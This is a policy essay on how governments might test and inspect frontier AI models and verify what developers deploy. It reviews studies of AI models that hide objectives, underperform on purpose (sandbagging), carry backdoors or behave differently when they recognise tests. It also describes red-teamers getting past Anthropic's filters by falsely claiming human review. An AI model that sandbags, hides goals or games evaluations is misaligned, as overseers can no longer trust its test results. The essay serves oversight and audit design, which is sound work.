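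The testers found several ways past the filters. In one case, they only had to claim falsely that a human had already reviewed the content. In another, they disguised harmful exchanges so well that Anthropic restructured the safeguards instead of just blocking that attack. The company says that deeper access made more sophisticated discoveries possible, and that the long collaboration also helped. At critical stages the two sides talked every day.

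This is useful testimony, but Anthropic didn't compare these testers with a second group that lacked the extra access. The company also has an interest in making the partnership look successful. Its admission that outsiders forced it to redesign a major safeguard is more convincing because it is a little embarrassing. Nothing on Anthropic's list of resources involves weights or activations. Information and a choice of versions seem to have helped testers a great deal in testing safeguards.

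### Four teams and a hidden objective

The best-known experiment on access levels favours deeper access. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to have a secret goal. They first taught it about supposed errors in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit some of these errors, and it began to exploit others too, although they had never rewarded it for doing so. Finally, they asked four teams to find out what was wrong with the model.

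The three teams that had the model's weights and training data all discovered its hidden objective, while the fourth team, which could only query the model, did not.

This result is weaker evidence for the value of having the weights than it seems, because the successful teams could also search the training data for suspicious material, and some of their best clues came from there. A government copy of the weights wouldn't include that data, but an inspector on the premises could ask to see it. Only one team worked without the weights, so its failure could also partly reflect bad luck or a poor choice of methods.

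Its failure may also be weak evidence of what black-box testers could do now. Marks and colleagues introduced a technique in which the tester has the model write the user's next message instead of the assistant's. The model may then reveal something it learned to hide when answering as the assistant. This technique doesn't require access to the weights, and it later did well in a much larger experiment.

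### AuditBench

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, planted 14 kinds of behaviour in Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B. The behaviours included flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, using example conversations or documents describing it. They also used two methods to train the models not to confess, which made 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

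An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. It ended each investigation with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the investigation counted as a success if any guess was right.

| Tools | Access needed | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary chat | Black-box | 35.5% |
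| Raw text for the model to continue, with a helper model writing varied prompts | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Asking for the user's next message, with a helper | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer, with a helper | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Changing activations to make the model more honest | White-box | 22.3% |

The three black-box techniques outperformed ordinary chat only when the agent had the helper. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that the techniques are valuable but that the agent needed support to use them well.

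White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% with chat to 46.9% on models where the researchers had planted the behaviour with documents and used the weaker training against confession. On models trained from example conversations, they made almost no difference on average. The better white-box tools included activation oracles, which are models that describe another model's activations in words. Two other popular tools for interpreting activations gave little benefit on any type of model.

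These results count against the assumption that more access always means better audits, but they don't show that the weights are useless. The agent was a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues found that it often failed to use good evidence. It sometimes hardly used a tool, and sometimes couldn't separate signal from noise or turn a clue into the right guess. Most of the tools for reading activations also used the same 50 general prompts, whereas a skilled inspector would choose prompts to follow up each suspicion.

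The black-box tools also had limits. They helped most on the models trained on documents, where the best tool reached more than 80%. The gains were modest on models trained on example conversations, and largely disappeared with the stronger training against confession. A developer or model that is good at hiding something might therefore defeat the tools that perform best on average.

"Black-box" testing also covers more than the chat window customers see. To use the three best tools, the tester has to control the exact text that goes into the model, including the start of the model's answer. Some developers don't allow this. A government relying on interface testing should require it in the agreement, because it is a small burden on the developer and doesn't expose the weights.

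### Secrets that a model uses but won't reveal

Black-box methods came out ahead in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), as they did in *AuditBench*. The 2025 paper trained models to know something and deny it, such as the secret word in a game. An AI auditor then tried to guess the secret with various kinds of help. White-box techniques consistently beat a baseline in which the auditor saw only the model's inputs and outputs, but other black-box methods were more successful.

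The researchers' explanation is that a model asked directly for the secret can refuse without drawing on the secret. Its activations then contain no trace of the answer, so a tool that reads them cannot detect it. An inspector with full access to a model therefore still has to get the model to use the hidden information, often with a good prompt.

Experiments can also overstate how well white-box methods work. In one version of the study's word game, training had biased the model's activations towards its secret, which made white-box techniques "unrealistically effective". Researchers usually plant secrets with a short burst of extra training, and such secrets may leave clearer traces than a goal that developed during months of ordinary training.

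### Models that underperform on purpose

A model is "sandbagging" when it deliberately does badly on a test. This is an especially serious problem for interface testing, because a government may clear a dangerous model that looks incapable. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied sandbagging in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* with two teams, mostly from AISI.

A red team prepared five models. It trained two to do worse than they could on certain tests ("sandbagging") by imitating a weaker model. The other three did not sandbag, but two of those had quirks, such as switching languages, that might make them look suspicious. A blue team had to say which models were sandbagging and on which tests.

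In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours. It could read transcripts, try different prompts and use deception probes, but it couldn't train the models. It classified only one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three honest models and said it was confident that "Cedar", one of the two sandbaggers, was the only model anyone should deploy.

In the second phase the team had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune the models. It identified Cedar as a sandbagger and became less suspicious of one honest model, but it also became less sure about the other sandbagger. It finished with two correct out of five, which is still worse than guessing.

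In the most promising result, Taylor and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. The blue team ran out of time to try this on the test where the second model was sandbagging, but the researchers think it would probably have detected the sandbagging. Other kinds of training worked badly, including training on tests where the model wasn't sandbagging.

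Fine-tuning was better for removing sandbagging than for proving it, because training on one correct example sometimes improved the honest models too. This is a serious drawback for someone investigating whether a model or its developer is being deceptive. It matters much less to an official who wants to know how dangerous the model could become, and who can use the higher score whether or not the model was sandbagging.

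The blue team had the weights in both phases, which differed only in the methods it could use, so the experiment doesn't compare testers who have the weights with testers who don't. In the first phase, the team's white-box probes correctly flagged one of the sandbaggers. But they also raised false alarms, and the team didn't trust them enough to rely on them. It got little use from its access to activations because it wasn't sure how to read them.

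Taylor and colleagues used only ten models, including those in an easier practice game, and one blue team, so they can't say how often any method would succeed. They also warn that models trained to underperform under specific conditions may be easier to unlock than a model that chose to underperform for its own reasons. But a real model that reasons about its strategy before answering might reveal that strategy in its written reasoning, which would give testers a way to catch it that they didn't have with the red team's models.

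### Which tests need which access

Taken together, these experiments support a mixed approach in which officials choose the access that suits each test.

| Test | Least access likely to be useful | What deeper access could add | Strength of the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous capabilities | Prompts to a helpful-only version with filters off | Fine-tuning, to see what a thief could do | Long practice, few published comparisons |
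| Safeguards | Prompts to versions with different levels of protection | Filter scores, internal documents and gradients | One developer's account |
| Hidden objectives | Many varied prompts, with control of the exact input | Training data and activations | Several experiments, with mixed results |
| Backdoors | Gradients and activations, unless testers can guess the trigger | Training records | Weak, and theory suggests hard limits |
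| Awareness of being tested | Written reasoning and realistic prompts | Activations, and the ability to change them | Suggestive, mostly from developers |
| Full capability after training | Fine-tuning | Custom training methods | One small experiment with a clear result |

**Dangerous capabilities.** Prompts are enough to find out what a cooperative model can do for an ordinary user. They can show that a model has a dangerous ability, since a correct answer is hard to fake, but they are worse at showing that it lacks one. A low score might mean that the model lacks the knowledge, that it is deliberately underperforming ("sandbagging"), or that the testers wrote poor prompts. Officials should therefore trust an interface test more when it finds a dangerous ability than when it finds none.

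Testers can evaluate safeguards almost entirely from outside, since most attackers work from there too. As Casper and colleagues argue, gradients allow stronger attacks on a model, and a tester could use them to find weaknesses faster. White-box attacks on the filters would be a useful addition, but the testers at Anthropic found many weaknesses without them.

An inspection for hidden objectives could start with cheap black-box tools and move on to activations if those tools turn up something odd. It should use several tools, because different tools find different behaviours. In *AuditBench*, an automated tester called Petri scored 30.9% overall, slightly worse than ordinary chat. But it helped the agent find one behaviour, excessive deference to users, in 41 of 64 investigations, compared with 17 for chat. Access to the training data may be as useful as access to the weights, as it was for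 Marks and colleagues' successful teams, and a developer can provide it on its own premises.

Interface testing is weakest at finding backdoors. Suppose a backdoor opens when a prompt contains a particular sequence of three tokens, and the model has a vocabulary of 100,000. There are 10¹⁵ possible sequences, so a tester who tried a million a second would need about 32 years to try them all. Some triggers are easier to guess, such as the name of a country, but testers can't count on that. With gradients, they can search for suspicious inputs instead of guessing.

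Even full access to the weights doesn't guarantee that an inspector will find a backdoor. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved under standard cryptographic assumptions that someone can plant a backdoor that no efficient black-box test will find. For certain simple types of model, they proved the same for testers who can see the whole model and its training data. Those models are very different from modern language models, so the second result suggests that inspectors could miss a backdoor in a language model's weights but doesn't prove it.

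The US government also needs less access than it seems. CAISI's backdoor work concerns systems from America's adversaries, and the Chinese models it has recently assessed have public weights, so it can examine them on its own machines without any new law. That does not cover closed American models, in which a disloyal employee, for example, could plant a backdoor. In that case, investigators might do better to start with the developer's training records than with the weights.

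Taylor and colleagues note that frontier models can behave differently when they recognise an evaluation. A tester with an interface can make the prompts more realistic and read the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. Reading the reasoning doesn't help if the model notices the test but doesn't mention it.

White-box access lets testers change a model's activations directly, which they can't do with prompts. In its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported that the model misbehaved more often in some tests after the company weakened activation patterns that seemed to represent the idea of being tested. This is probably the best single argument for letting government inspectors work with activations. But it is a developer's study of its own model, and changing activations can damage a model's behaviour in ways unrelated to tests, as the poor result for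 honesty steering in *AuditBench* suggests.

To test a model's full capability after fine-tuning, officials need more than the ability to send prompts, but they don't need custody of the weights. The developer can train a private version on its own servers, using examples the officials upload, and let them prompt it. Officials who want to design their own training method would need more control, which they could have on the developer's premises.

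The main difficulty is secrecy. In AISI's experiment, the training example had to come from the test that the model was sandbagging on. For a test of weapons knowledge, that could mean giving the developer a correct answer to a classified question, which is far more sensitive than the question alone. The government would then need a cleared room, a TEE or its own copy of the weights, even though the method needs only one line of training data.

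## Whether the government can trust what the developer shows it

Inspectors can choose the right test, run it correctly and still clear a dangerous model if the developer gives them the wrong file. This could be fraud or a mistake. Schnabl and colleagues point out that a company can accidentally deploy a different version from the one it had audited. The government therefore needs a way to check that the model it inspects is the one the public uses.

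### Four ways an inspection can mislead

A developer might show inspectors a tamer model than the one it sells. It might show them the right model and change it a week later, by retraining it or by compressing it to save money. Its logs might be missing some of what the model did, or all records of a model that only employees use. If the developer can read the test questions, it can train the model on the answers, or program its servers to recognise the questions and send them to a better-behaved model.

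A government copy prevents only the last of these.

| Problem | Inspection in the developer's custody | Government copy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong model | Possible | Just as possible |
| Later changes | Possible, though inspectors can return | The copy stays the same while the public model changes |
| Incomplete logs | Possible | The weights come without logs, so officials still have to ask the developer for them |
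| Developer sees the tests | Possible on the developer's machines | Avoided |

The checks have to work against a developer that is trying to cheat, because a government inspects partly in case the developer has something to hide. Honest mix-ups and convenient omissions are likely to be more common, since deliberately substituting another model would probably take several engineers, any of whom could report it.

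### Committing to a hash

The basic remedy is to make the developer commit to one set of weights in advance by giving the agency a hash of them. The hash reveals nothing useful about the weights, and the developer can't feasibly construct a different file with the same hash. The developer can still lie about which model it uses, but it now has to make a claim specific enough for someone to disprove.

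A full check could run as follows:

1. Before the inspection, the developer signs a statement containing the hash of the weights it will deploy, along with hashes of the filters, standing instructions and settings that go with them.
2. The inspectors compute the hash of the file on the inspection machine. They use their own program, because the developer's program could simply print the expected answer. If the hashes match, they run their tests.
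3. After release, the developer records each query, the answer, and the settings and random numbers that the model used to produce it. Every day it sends the agency a hash of the whole log, so it can't rewrite the log later.
4. The agency then picks entries at random.
5. The inspectors re-run those queries on the inspected weights and compare the answers with the ones in the log.

The developer commits to the weights before it sees any questions, so it can't retrain that model to pass. It also commits to the log before it learns which entries the inspectors will check. If it knew in advance, it could use the inspected model only for the queries in those entries.

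The hash also makes later changes detectable, because any update to the weights produces a new one. The developer would have to file the new hash and explain what changed, and the agency could decide whether to inspect again. Companies update their models often, so requiring a full inspection every time would be impractical. A short set of repeat tests might be enough for a minor update.

### What 300 checks can find

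Suppose a developer secretly uses another model to answer 1% of queries. A single random check has a 99% chance of missing it. The chance that 300 independent checks all miss it is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the inspectors have about a 95% chance of finding at least one case.

The number of checks inspectors need depends on the fraction of answers that come from the other model and hardly at all on total traffic, so 300 checks work as well for a billion queries as for a million. As with rare bad answers in interface testing, inspectors need about 30 checks if the other model answers 10% of queries, and about 30,000 if it answers one in 10,000.

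Random sampling is good at catching a developer that routinely serves a different model from the one inspected, but bad at catching one that does so for a single customer. The agency could reduce this problem by requiring a list of every deployed version and who uses it, then sampling each version's users separately.

Customers may object to officials reading their conversations. The agency could instead send its own queries from ordinary accounts and keep the answers. This would protect privacy, but the agency would learn only how the developer treats those accounts.

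Planted queries can also help test the log. If the developer leaves a random 1% of queries out of the log, an agency that planted 300 again has about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. This works only if the developer can't tell which queries came from the agency, so the agency would have to make them look like ordinary traffic.

### What the calculation assumes

The 95% figure assumes that the checks are unpredictable, that the inspectors sample from all the traffic, and that they can tell when a different model wrote an answer. The last assumption is the hardest to satisfy.

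Even the same model can give different answers to the same prompt. Models usually pick each token partly at random, which is why the developer has to record the random numbers. Rounding also causes differences. In a common number format, a computer that adds 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracts 100,000,000 gets 0, because the format can't store 100,000,001 exactly. If it does the subtraction first, it gets 1. AI chips add up long lists of numbers, and the order can depend on the type of chip and on how many other customers' requests the machine is handling. The differences are tiny, but one of them can occasionally change a token, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

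Inspectors can avoid much of this problem by feeding the recorded answer back into the inspected model and reading the probability it gives to each token. One odd token then doesn't invalidate the comparison. If the inspected model produced the answer, the probabilities should nearly match the ones the developer recorded. The inspectors would have to decide beforehand how large a difference to accept.

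A tolerance that is too strict causes false alarms. If an honest answer fails the comparison one time in 1,000, 300 checks have about a 26% chance of producing at least one false alarm. A mismatch should therefore lead to an investigation before any fine.

A tolerance that is too loose lets similar models through. A developer might serve a slightly retrained version that behaves differently only on certain subjects. If that version handles 1% of traffic and inspectors can recognise only one in ten of its answers, 300 checks have only about a 26% chance of catching it, and inspectors would need about 3,000 to reach 95%. A backdoored version could be even harder to catch, because it might behave exactly like the inspected model until someone uses the trigger.

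*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) analyses how to control this variation, among other implementation problems. Before relying on the calculation, an agency should measure the variation on each developer's system by re-running queries that it knows came from the inspected model.

Sampling answers also can't reveal a model that the public never uses. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing the computing work a company declares with what its data centres could have done, using power meters among other evidence. If a cluster used enough electricity for 30 days of full operation and the declared work accounts for only 24, the company has to explain the other six. It may have a good explanation, such as failed runs, so the gap is better treated as a reason to ask questions than as proof of a secret model.

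### Huawei's source code in Britain

Britain spent about a decade on a similar problem with telephone equipment. In November 2010 the Chinese company Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, under an arrangement with the British government. Huawei owned it, but the centre's staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. They examined Huawei's source code for weaknesses that could put British networks at risk.

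Telephone networks run binaries, the machine instructions that a program called a compiler produces from source code. If inspectors can't show that the source code they read produces the binary in use, they may be studying the wrong program.

The centre first tried to match the two in 2011. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board (2020), the attempt failed because a team at Huawei's headquarters had been sending only the code for the features that British operators had bought. In December 2016, Huawei promised to send the full code.

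The government set up the oversight board for the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in 2014. The head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) came to chair it, with a senior Huawei executive as deputy. The board's 2017 report, *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre*, still concluded that HCSEC had met its obligation to provide assurance that the risks were under control.

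The HCSEC Oversight Board was less confident a year later, and said in July 2018 that it could offer "only limited assurance". It reported that Huawei had sent all its code again, in packages that contained more than the old ones. But Huawei's build process wasn't repeatable, so compiling the code again didn't reliably produce the same binary. After a lot of work on four products, Huawei and HCSEC had got matching binaries for one.

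In March 2019 the HCSEC Oversight Board (2019) reported that no British operator had been able to install even that one version, because it depended on other software that didn't fit their networks. The board said it could not be confident that the products in British networks were built from the code the centre had examined. The centre had found leftovers from earlier builds on the machines that compiled the code, tools that didn't always give the same result, and components with the same version number but different contents. It had described many of these problems in 2016, but Huawei rejected its findings at the time.

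By the September 2020 report, the centre had matched eight product builds, nine years after its first attempt. Each match was still a "bespoke project", and the NCSC doubted that Huawei could keep it up. Huawei had also supplied five versions of its 5G base station to four British operators, so inspecting one version didn't cover the others.

The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* found that matching was progressing as expected, and noted Huawei's promise to extend matching to every network product it sold in Britain from December 2020. By then the government had decided to remove Huawei from Britain's 5G networks by 2027, after new US sanctions made the NCSC doubt that it could provide enough assurance about some future products.

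The centre's work was still useful. In 2018, its staff of about 38 completed 39 product evaluations and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British operators. In 2019, it found critical flaws that led the NCSC to order Huawei to rewrite some of its code. The NCSC attributed the defects to poor engineering and didn't believe Chinese state interference had caused them. So even when a company cooperates, a government can struggle to verify its product if the company's engineers never designed their process to allow for verification.

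Matching should be easier for AI weights, because the weights file needs no compiler and inspectors can compare hashes directly. But developers often compress or convert weights before serving them, which changes the hash. They would need to make that process repeatable, so that inspectors could start from the original weights and get the same result. The software around the model is ordinary code, and could have every problem that the centre found at Huawei. A sensible law would make the developer demonstrate a match before the first inspection, instead of giving it years to work towards one.

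### Who holds the machine

Serving every answer from a trusted execution environment (TEE), as Schnabl and colleagues propose, would avoid the need for sampling. A customer who got a bad answer could take the signed record to a regulator. But this depends on the attestation report being genuine, and the developer or its cloud provider physically holds the chip that signs it.

The usual TEE design protects data from the company that runs the machine's software, but relies on that company not to tamper with the hardware. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on one of the main TEE technologies, explains that customers must trust the cloud company as the physical host, but need not trust it as the operator of the software that divides the machine among them. This compromise is reasonable for a bank renting space from a cloud company, but much less so for a government inspecting a developer that owns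 the machine and wants to pass the inspection.

In 2025 researchers disclosed practical attacks that require physical access to the machine. *Attestable Audit* (2026; not the Schnabl et al. paper *Attestable Audits*) says that one of them, TEE.fail, can extract the secret keys that sign attestation reports, using equipment that costs less than $1,000. An attacker with those keys can forge a report. SecurityWeek reports that the attack works on the latest TEEs from Intel and AMD, and that it also breaks attestation for Nvidia's AI chips, which relies on those TEEs.

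Two guarantees therefore failed. A developer with the machine might produce a valid-looking report for a model that never ran, and might also read the government's secret questions. The price of the equipment would not deter any AI company. The obstacles are getting people to tamper with a server and the risk that one of them will disclose it.

Intel and AMD replied that their products aren't meant to resist attacks requiring physical access. That is consistent with the primer's description, but a government that wants to use a TEE against the machine's owner needs it to resist those attacks, because the owner has physical access. Georgia Tech's *New Physical Attacks are Quickly Diluting Secure Enclave Defenses*, a notice about research by Daniel Genkin, quotes an Ars Technica article on how heavily cloud services, finance and defence contractors rely on TEEs. Many of those customers face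 less risk than the government would, because their cloud provider has little reason to attack them.

A software update won't remove the underlying weakness. *TEE Anchor* (2026) says that a full fix requires changes to the processor's encryption hardware, so machines already in data centres would stay vulnerable. Schnabl and colleagues assumed that memory encryption would keep out physical attackers. Their prototype used Amazon's TEEs, but that assumption would no longer hold if someone extended the prototype to current Intel or AMD chips.

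Moving the machine to a government building would reverse the problem, because officials could try to extract the weights. *Attestable Audit* recommends a neutral host with no reason to cheat either side, and describes cloud companies as natural candidates because they keep outsiders away from their machines. A neutral cloud company may be hard to find for frontier AI, because the largest ones also develop models or invest in developers. In the Gemini pilot, Google was both the cloud provider and the model's owner.

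Even with a neutral host, the government has to know that the machine is at the host's site. An ordinary attestation report doesn't show this. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) warns that an operator could produce a valid report while keeping the machine under its own physical control. It proposes adding a second signed report, from a separate security chip, to show that the machine belongs to a known cloud provider. *TEE Anchor* similarly proposes that an organisation vouch for its machines. Both methods replace some trust in the chip with trust in the company that guards it, and that company's reputation gives it a reason to behave.

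For a single inspection, it is simpler for government staff to watch the machine. They could bring a new server to the developer's premises, let the developer examine it, seal the case with the developer, and stay with it until the test ends. This is less convenient than remote inspection, but it is a cheap way to guard against physical tampering during a test that lasts a day or two. It would be impractical for the thousands of machines that serve the public.

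### Hardware that both sides control

Baker and colleagues look for ways to check AI companies' computing without relying entirely on the chips' built-in security. They write about agreements between rival countries and focus on systems that use thousands of AI chips for months. They propose six largely independent layers of verification, so that if a cheat gets past one, another may still catch them.

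One layer uses features inside the AI chips, such as TEEs, and has the weaknesses already described. Two others use equipment outside the chips. Network taps would record the data that passes between chips and check it against what the company says it is running. Sensors would measure things like power use to estimate how much computing took place. Both sides would vet the taps, and the analysis could run on a small cluster of computers that both sides physically secure.

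Such a cluster would suit the sampling check. The developer could load the committed weights onto it in a room with two locks, so that neither side could enter alone. A tap that both sides had examined would record queries and answers as they left the production servers, and this record would be harder to falsify than the developer's own log. The cluster would then re-run a random sample and report only whether each answer matched. Officials wouldn't see the customers' conversations or the weights, and the developer wouldn't know which entries the cluster had sampled.

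The hardware in the room could still contain a hidden flaw from the factory. The two sides could reduce that risk by buying more machines than they need, using some chosen at random and taking others apart to inspect them. A government and a company in the same country might manage this more easily than two rival states, because they could probably agree on a supplier.

Much of this equipment doesn't exist yet. Baker and colleagues judged in July 2025 that companies or states could probably get around the hardware-based layers until research and infrastructure improved substantially. They wanted better ways to check from network data that a cluster ran only the declared work, and tests for code designed to fool a partial re-run. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O’Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also lists protection against tampering by well-resourced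 attackers, potentially including states, as an open challenge. A jointly guarded room reduces the need for that protection, because an attacker would first have to pass both sets of guards.

The other three layers are protected channels for whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence work, all of which rely on people. Baker and colleagues consider these layers the most readily available, though their effectiveness depends on how many people take part in a deception and how loyal they are. For a US agency dealing with an American company, I expect interviews and whistleblowers to be more useful in the near term than network taps.

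 An engineer who helped to swap the models would know about it, and inspectors can start asking questions without inventing any new equipment.

### Whether anyone can trust the inspector

These checks help the government trust the developer. The public and the developer also have to trust the government's account of what it found, and recent changes at CAISI, the US testing agency, have made that harder.

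In October, the Trump administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information. The officials would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the agency.

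On November 8 the Associated Press reported, citing two anonymous former officials, that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Critics fear that the White House could politicise the agency's decisions, or that its findings could be altered or muted to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the agency more prominence and money. The White House didn't answer the AP's specific questions about CAISSI.

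None of this is evidence that anyone has changed a test result, but the agency has few defences if someone tries. It has had no permanent leader since its last director resigned after a few months, and the one before him lost the job within days of being hired. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It has published little since the pause in June, so outsiders have few findings to compare with what officials say about American models.

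An administration might press for a good result for a company it favours or a bad one for a company it is fighting, as the Pentagon was fighting Anthropic for much of 2026. Baker and colleagues warn that verification can concentrate information and power, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

The Huawei centre had stronger formal protections, although they addressed the opposite danger, that the company would influence its inspectors. Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence every year and found mostly small, specific problems. In the 2020 report, for instance, the auditors noted three cases in which Huawei received findings before the NCSC or the operators did. The board published its reports, which Huawei's representative also agreed to. In 2021 the board insisted that the NCSC must be free to choose which products the centre examined, after a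 contractual matter had limited that choice in practice.

Huawei's ownership of the centre also caused problems. When the United States put Huawei's British business on a trade blacklist in 2019, the listing also covered the centre, which then had difficulty getting some of its testing tools. Huawei and the NCSC moved the centre into a separate company in November 2020. An AI inspectorate would do better to belong to neither the developer nor the office that decides what to do with its findings.

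Congress could give CAISSI a director with a fixed term, require a yearly outside audit, and require the agency to publish at least a summary of each inspection. Inspection in the developer's custody adds another safeguard, because the developer can keep its own log of the tests. If officials misreport a result, the developer can show the log to a court or a cleared reviewer. A developer whose model failed tests run on a government copy would have no such log and would have to rely on what the government chose to disclose.

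## How much attack surface each form of access adds

Attack surface means every place, person, machine and connection through which an attacker could reach the weights. Any government access adds some, because it lets new people interact with the model. A government copy adds the most, because it puts the full weights in another location while the developer's copies stay as exposed as before.

### RAND's list of attacks

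In 2024 RAND listed 38 ways to steal model weights, in nine categories that range from stolen passwords to a military takeover of the data centre. Attackers have used the vast majority of them against real systems, and some are cheap, such as a $180 USB cable with a hidden chip that lets an attacker control a computer remotely. RAND judged that eight of the methods were probably feasible only for capable state groups. It also assumed that these groups had other methods that were not on the list, which is now more than two years old.

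RAND warned that strong protection against one category of attack doesn't make up for weak protection against another. A company with excellent software security can still lose its weights to a bribed employee. If the government takes a copy, a second site needs protection against every category too. Thieves could go after the agency's software, passwords, locks, suppliers or staff, which covers nearly all the categories on RAND's list.

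Inspection gives attackers fewer routes to the weights than taking a copy does. An inspector on the premises could lose a password, carry in an infected device or take a bribe. In remote inspection, an attacker could break the chip's protections or hide something in the approved code. In interface-only testing, an attacker could steal a tester's account or collect enough of the model's answers to imitate it.

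| What is added | Transfer | On-site inspection | Remote inspection | Interface-only testing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full copies | At least one | None, except versions that inspectors fine-tune | None, or one encrypted copy at an outside host | None |
| Sites | At least one | A room in an existing building | None, or the host's data centre | None |
| Networks | A government network that holds the weights | A few workstations on the developer's isolated network | A channel for code going in and results coming out | Test accounts |
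| Administrators | Everyone who runs the government's machines | None | The host's staff, who see only encrypted data if the hardware works | None |
| Contractors | The agency's suppliers and maintenance firms | Any the agency sends as inspectors | The host and the makers of the protected software | Any the agency hires as testers |
| Transport | A trip for every version | None | An encrypted upload, if there is an outside host | None |
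| Backups | The agency's own, with full weights | The developer's, which may include fine-tuned versions | Encrypted files | Prompts and answers |
| Deletion | The developer can't verify it | The developer does it | The processor destroys its key, but encrypted files may remain | The developer closes the accounts |

### Copies, backups and deletion

RAND's list of 38 attack methods includes "additional (less secure) copies of sensitive data". Attackers once got Uber's user data from backups that the company protected less well than its main database. In 2017 a Heathrow Airport employee carrying the airport's security plans on an unencrypted USB drive dropped it in the street. The security team may not know about such copies, for example when a researcher makes one for a quick experiment or a training run leaves files behind.

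A government laboratory would make extra copies during ordinary testing. It might have the original file, a version converted to run on its own machines, and five fully fine-tuned versions. If it backed up each of these once, it would hold 14 full-size copies. For a model with 2 terabytes of weights, that is 28 terabytes that somebody has to track and eventually destroy. The laboratory could reduce this by choosing to store only the changes that fine-tuning made, or to leave the weights out of its backups.

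Inspectors on the developer's premises also create fine-tuned versions, but the developer can delete those itself. The developer can't verify whether an agency has deleted the versions it holds, and organisations are often careless with old equipment. RAND cites several companies that threw away hard drives without properly destroying the data.

### Administrators, contractors and inspectors

Some experts RAND interviewed insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access to them falls to the low tens. Others thought this was unnecessary or unrealistic. On the stricter view, even a small government site adds a significant number of people. If the agency required two authorised people to be present at all times, it would need at least nine people working 40-hour weeks, before allowing for holidays or illness.

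A data centre also needs people who have nothing to do with AI. In the 2013 breach of the retailer Target, attackers first compromised its heating and air-conditioning contractor, then used the contractor's access to reach customer data. A government site would have its own cooling engineers, chip suppliers and network technicians. Even if the agency vetted them all, attackers would have more people they could try to bribe or deceive.

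The number of recipients might also grow. According to WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026), the government would choose the "trusted partners" that get early access under the June 2026 order. Each partner adds some accounts if it uses the model through an interface, or another site where the weights are stored if it receives them.

Inspection also creates a risk through the accounts given to inspectors. RAND was particularly worried about credentials that a company issues for administrative or compliance reasons, because they often bypass its other defences and may belong to people who know little about security. An inspector's account could easily become one of these. The attack methods RAND identifies include access that an organisation has knowingly approved, and its example is an FBI tool for monitoring internet traffic. An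 inspector's account should therefore give access only to the model under inspection.

Transport is probably the easiest part of a transfer to secure. The developer can encrypt the drive and send the key separately, so a thief would have to steal both. The number of trips could still become a nuisance. If five developers each release six versions a year and the agency wants them all, it has to organise 30 deliveries a year.

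### The LLaMA leak

In February 2023, Meta gave LLaMA's weights only to recipients it chose, but the model was online within weeks. Hurel and colleagues blame human and technical errors, made worse by inadequate protection. They cite a June 2023 letter in which two US senators complained to Meta's chief executive that the company had released the model without "restricting access to the underlying data, software, and model".

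S. 2938, a bill by Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, has no rule on how the Energy Department should store the model weights it collects.

Part of Meta's mistake was giving the LLaMA weights to many recipients. If 100 recipients each have an independent 1% chance of leaking a file, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them does (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). A single classified laboratory is therefore much less likely to repeat the LLaMA leak than a large group of academics. But the difference shrinks if the laboratory passes the weights on to contractors, other agencies or outside assessors, as it might for a large testing programme.

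### RUSI's ratings of access and risk

Hurel and colleagues wrote their 2026 study for RUSI, a British defence think tank. They developed a matrix that rates how much each kind of access contributes to each kind of security risk. "High" means that the access is a main route for the attack, which would be much harder without it. "Medium" means that the access helps noticeably, and "low" that it helps only a little or indirectly. These are some of the ratings:

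| Kind of access | Model theft | Accidental exposure | Bypassing safeguards | Stolen credentials |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sending queries and reading answers | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Reading the model's internals | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | Medium | High | Medium |
| Access to the computers that run the model | Medium | Medium | Low | High |

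Reading a model's internals gets the worst ratings for theft and accidental exposure because someone with this access might copy the weights or leave them in a badly configured storage folder. Queries get a medium rating for theft because a thief can train an imitation of the model on large numbers of its answers. Hurel and colleagues consider the ability to change the model the riskiest kind of access overall, since an attacker could add a backdoor or remove the model's safeguards. An inspector who fine-tunes a model has this ability, so the developer should provide a separate version that it will never release to customers.

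The ratings are expert judgements, not measurements. The study drew on 39 experts, including some from frontier AI companies, and had Google's support. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and want other researchers to test them against real incidents. The study also excludes government regulators and law enforcement, for whom the risks could be higher or lower. Officials may have gone through stricter vetting than private evaluators, but foreign spies may also be more interested in them.

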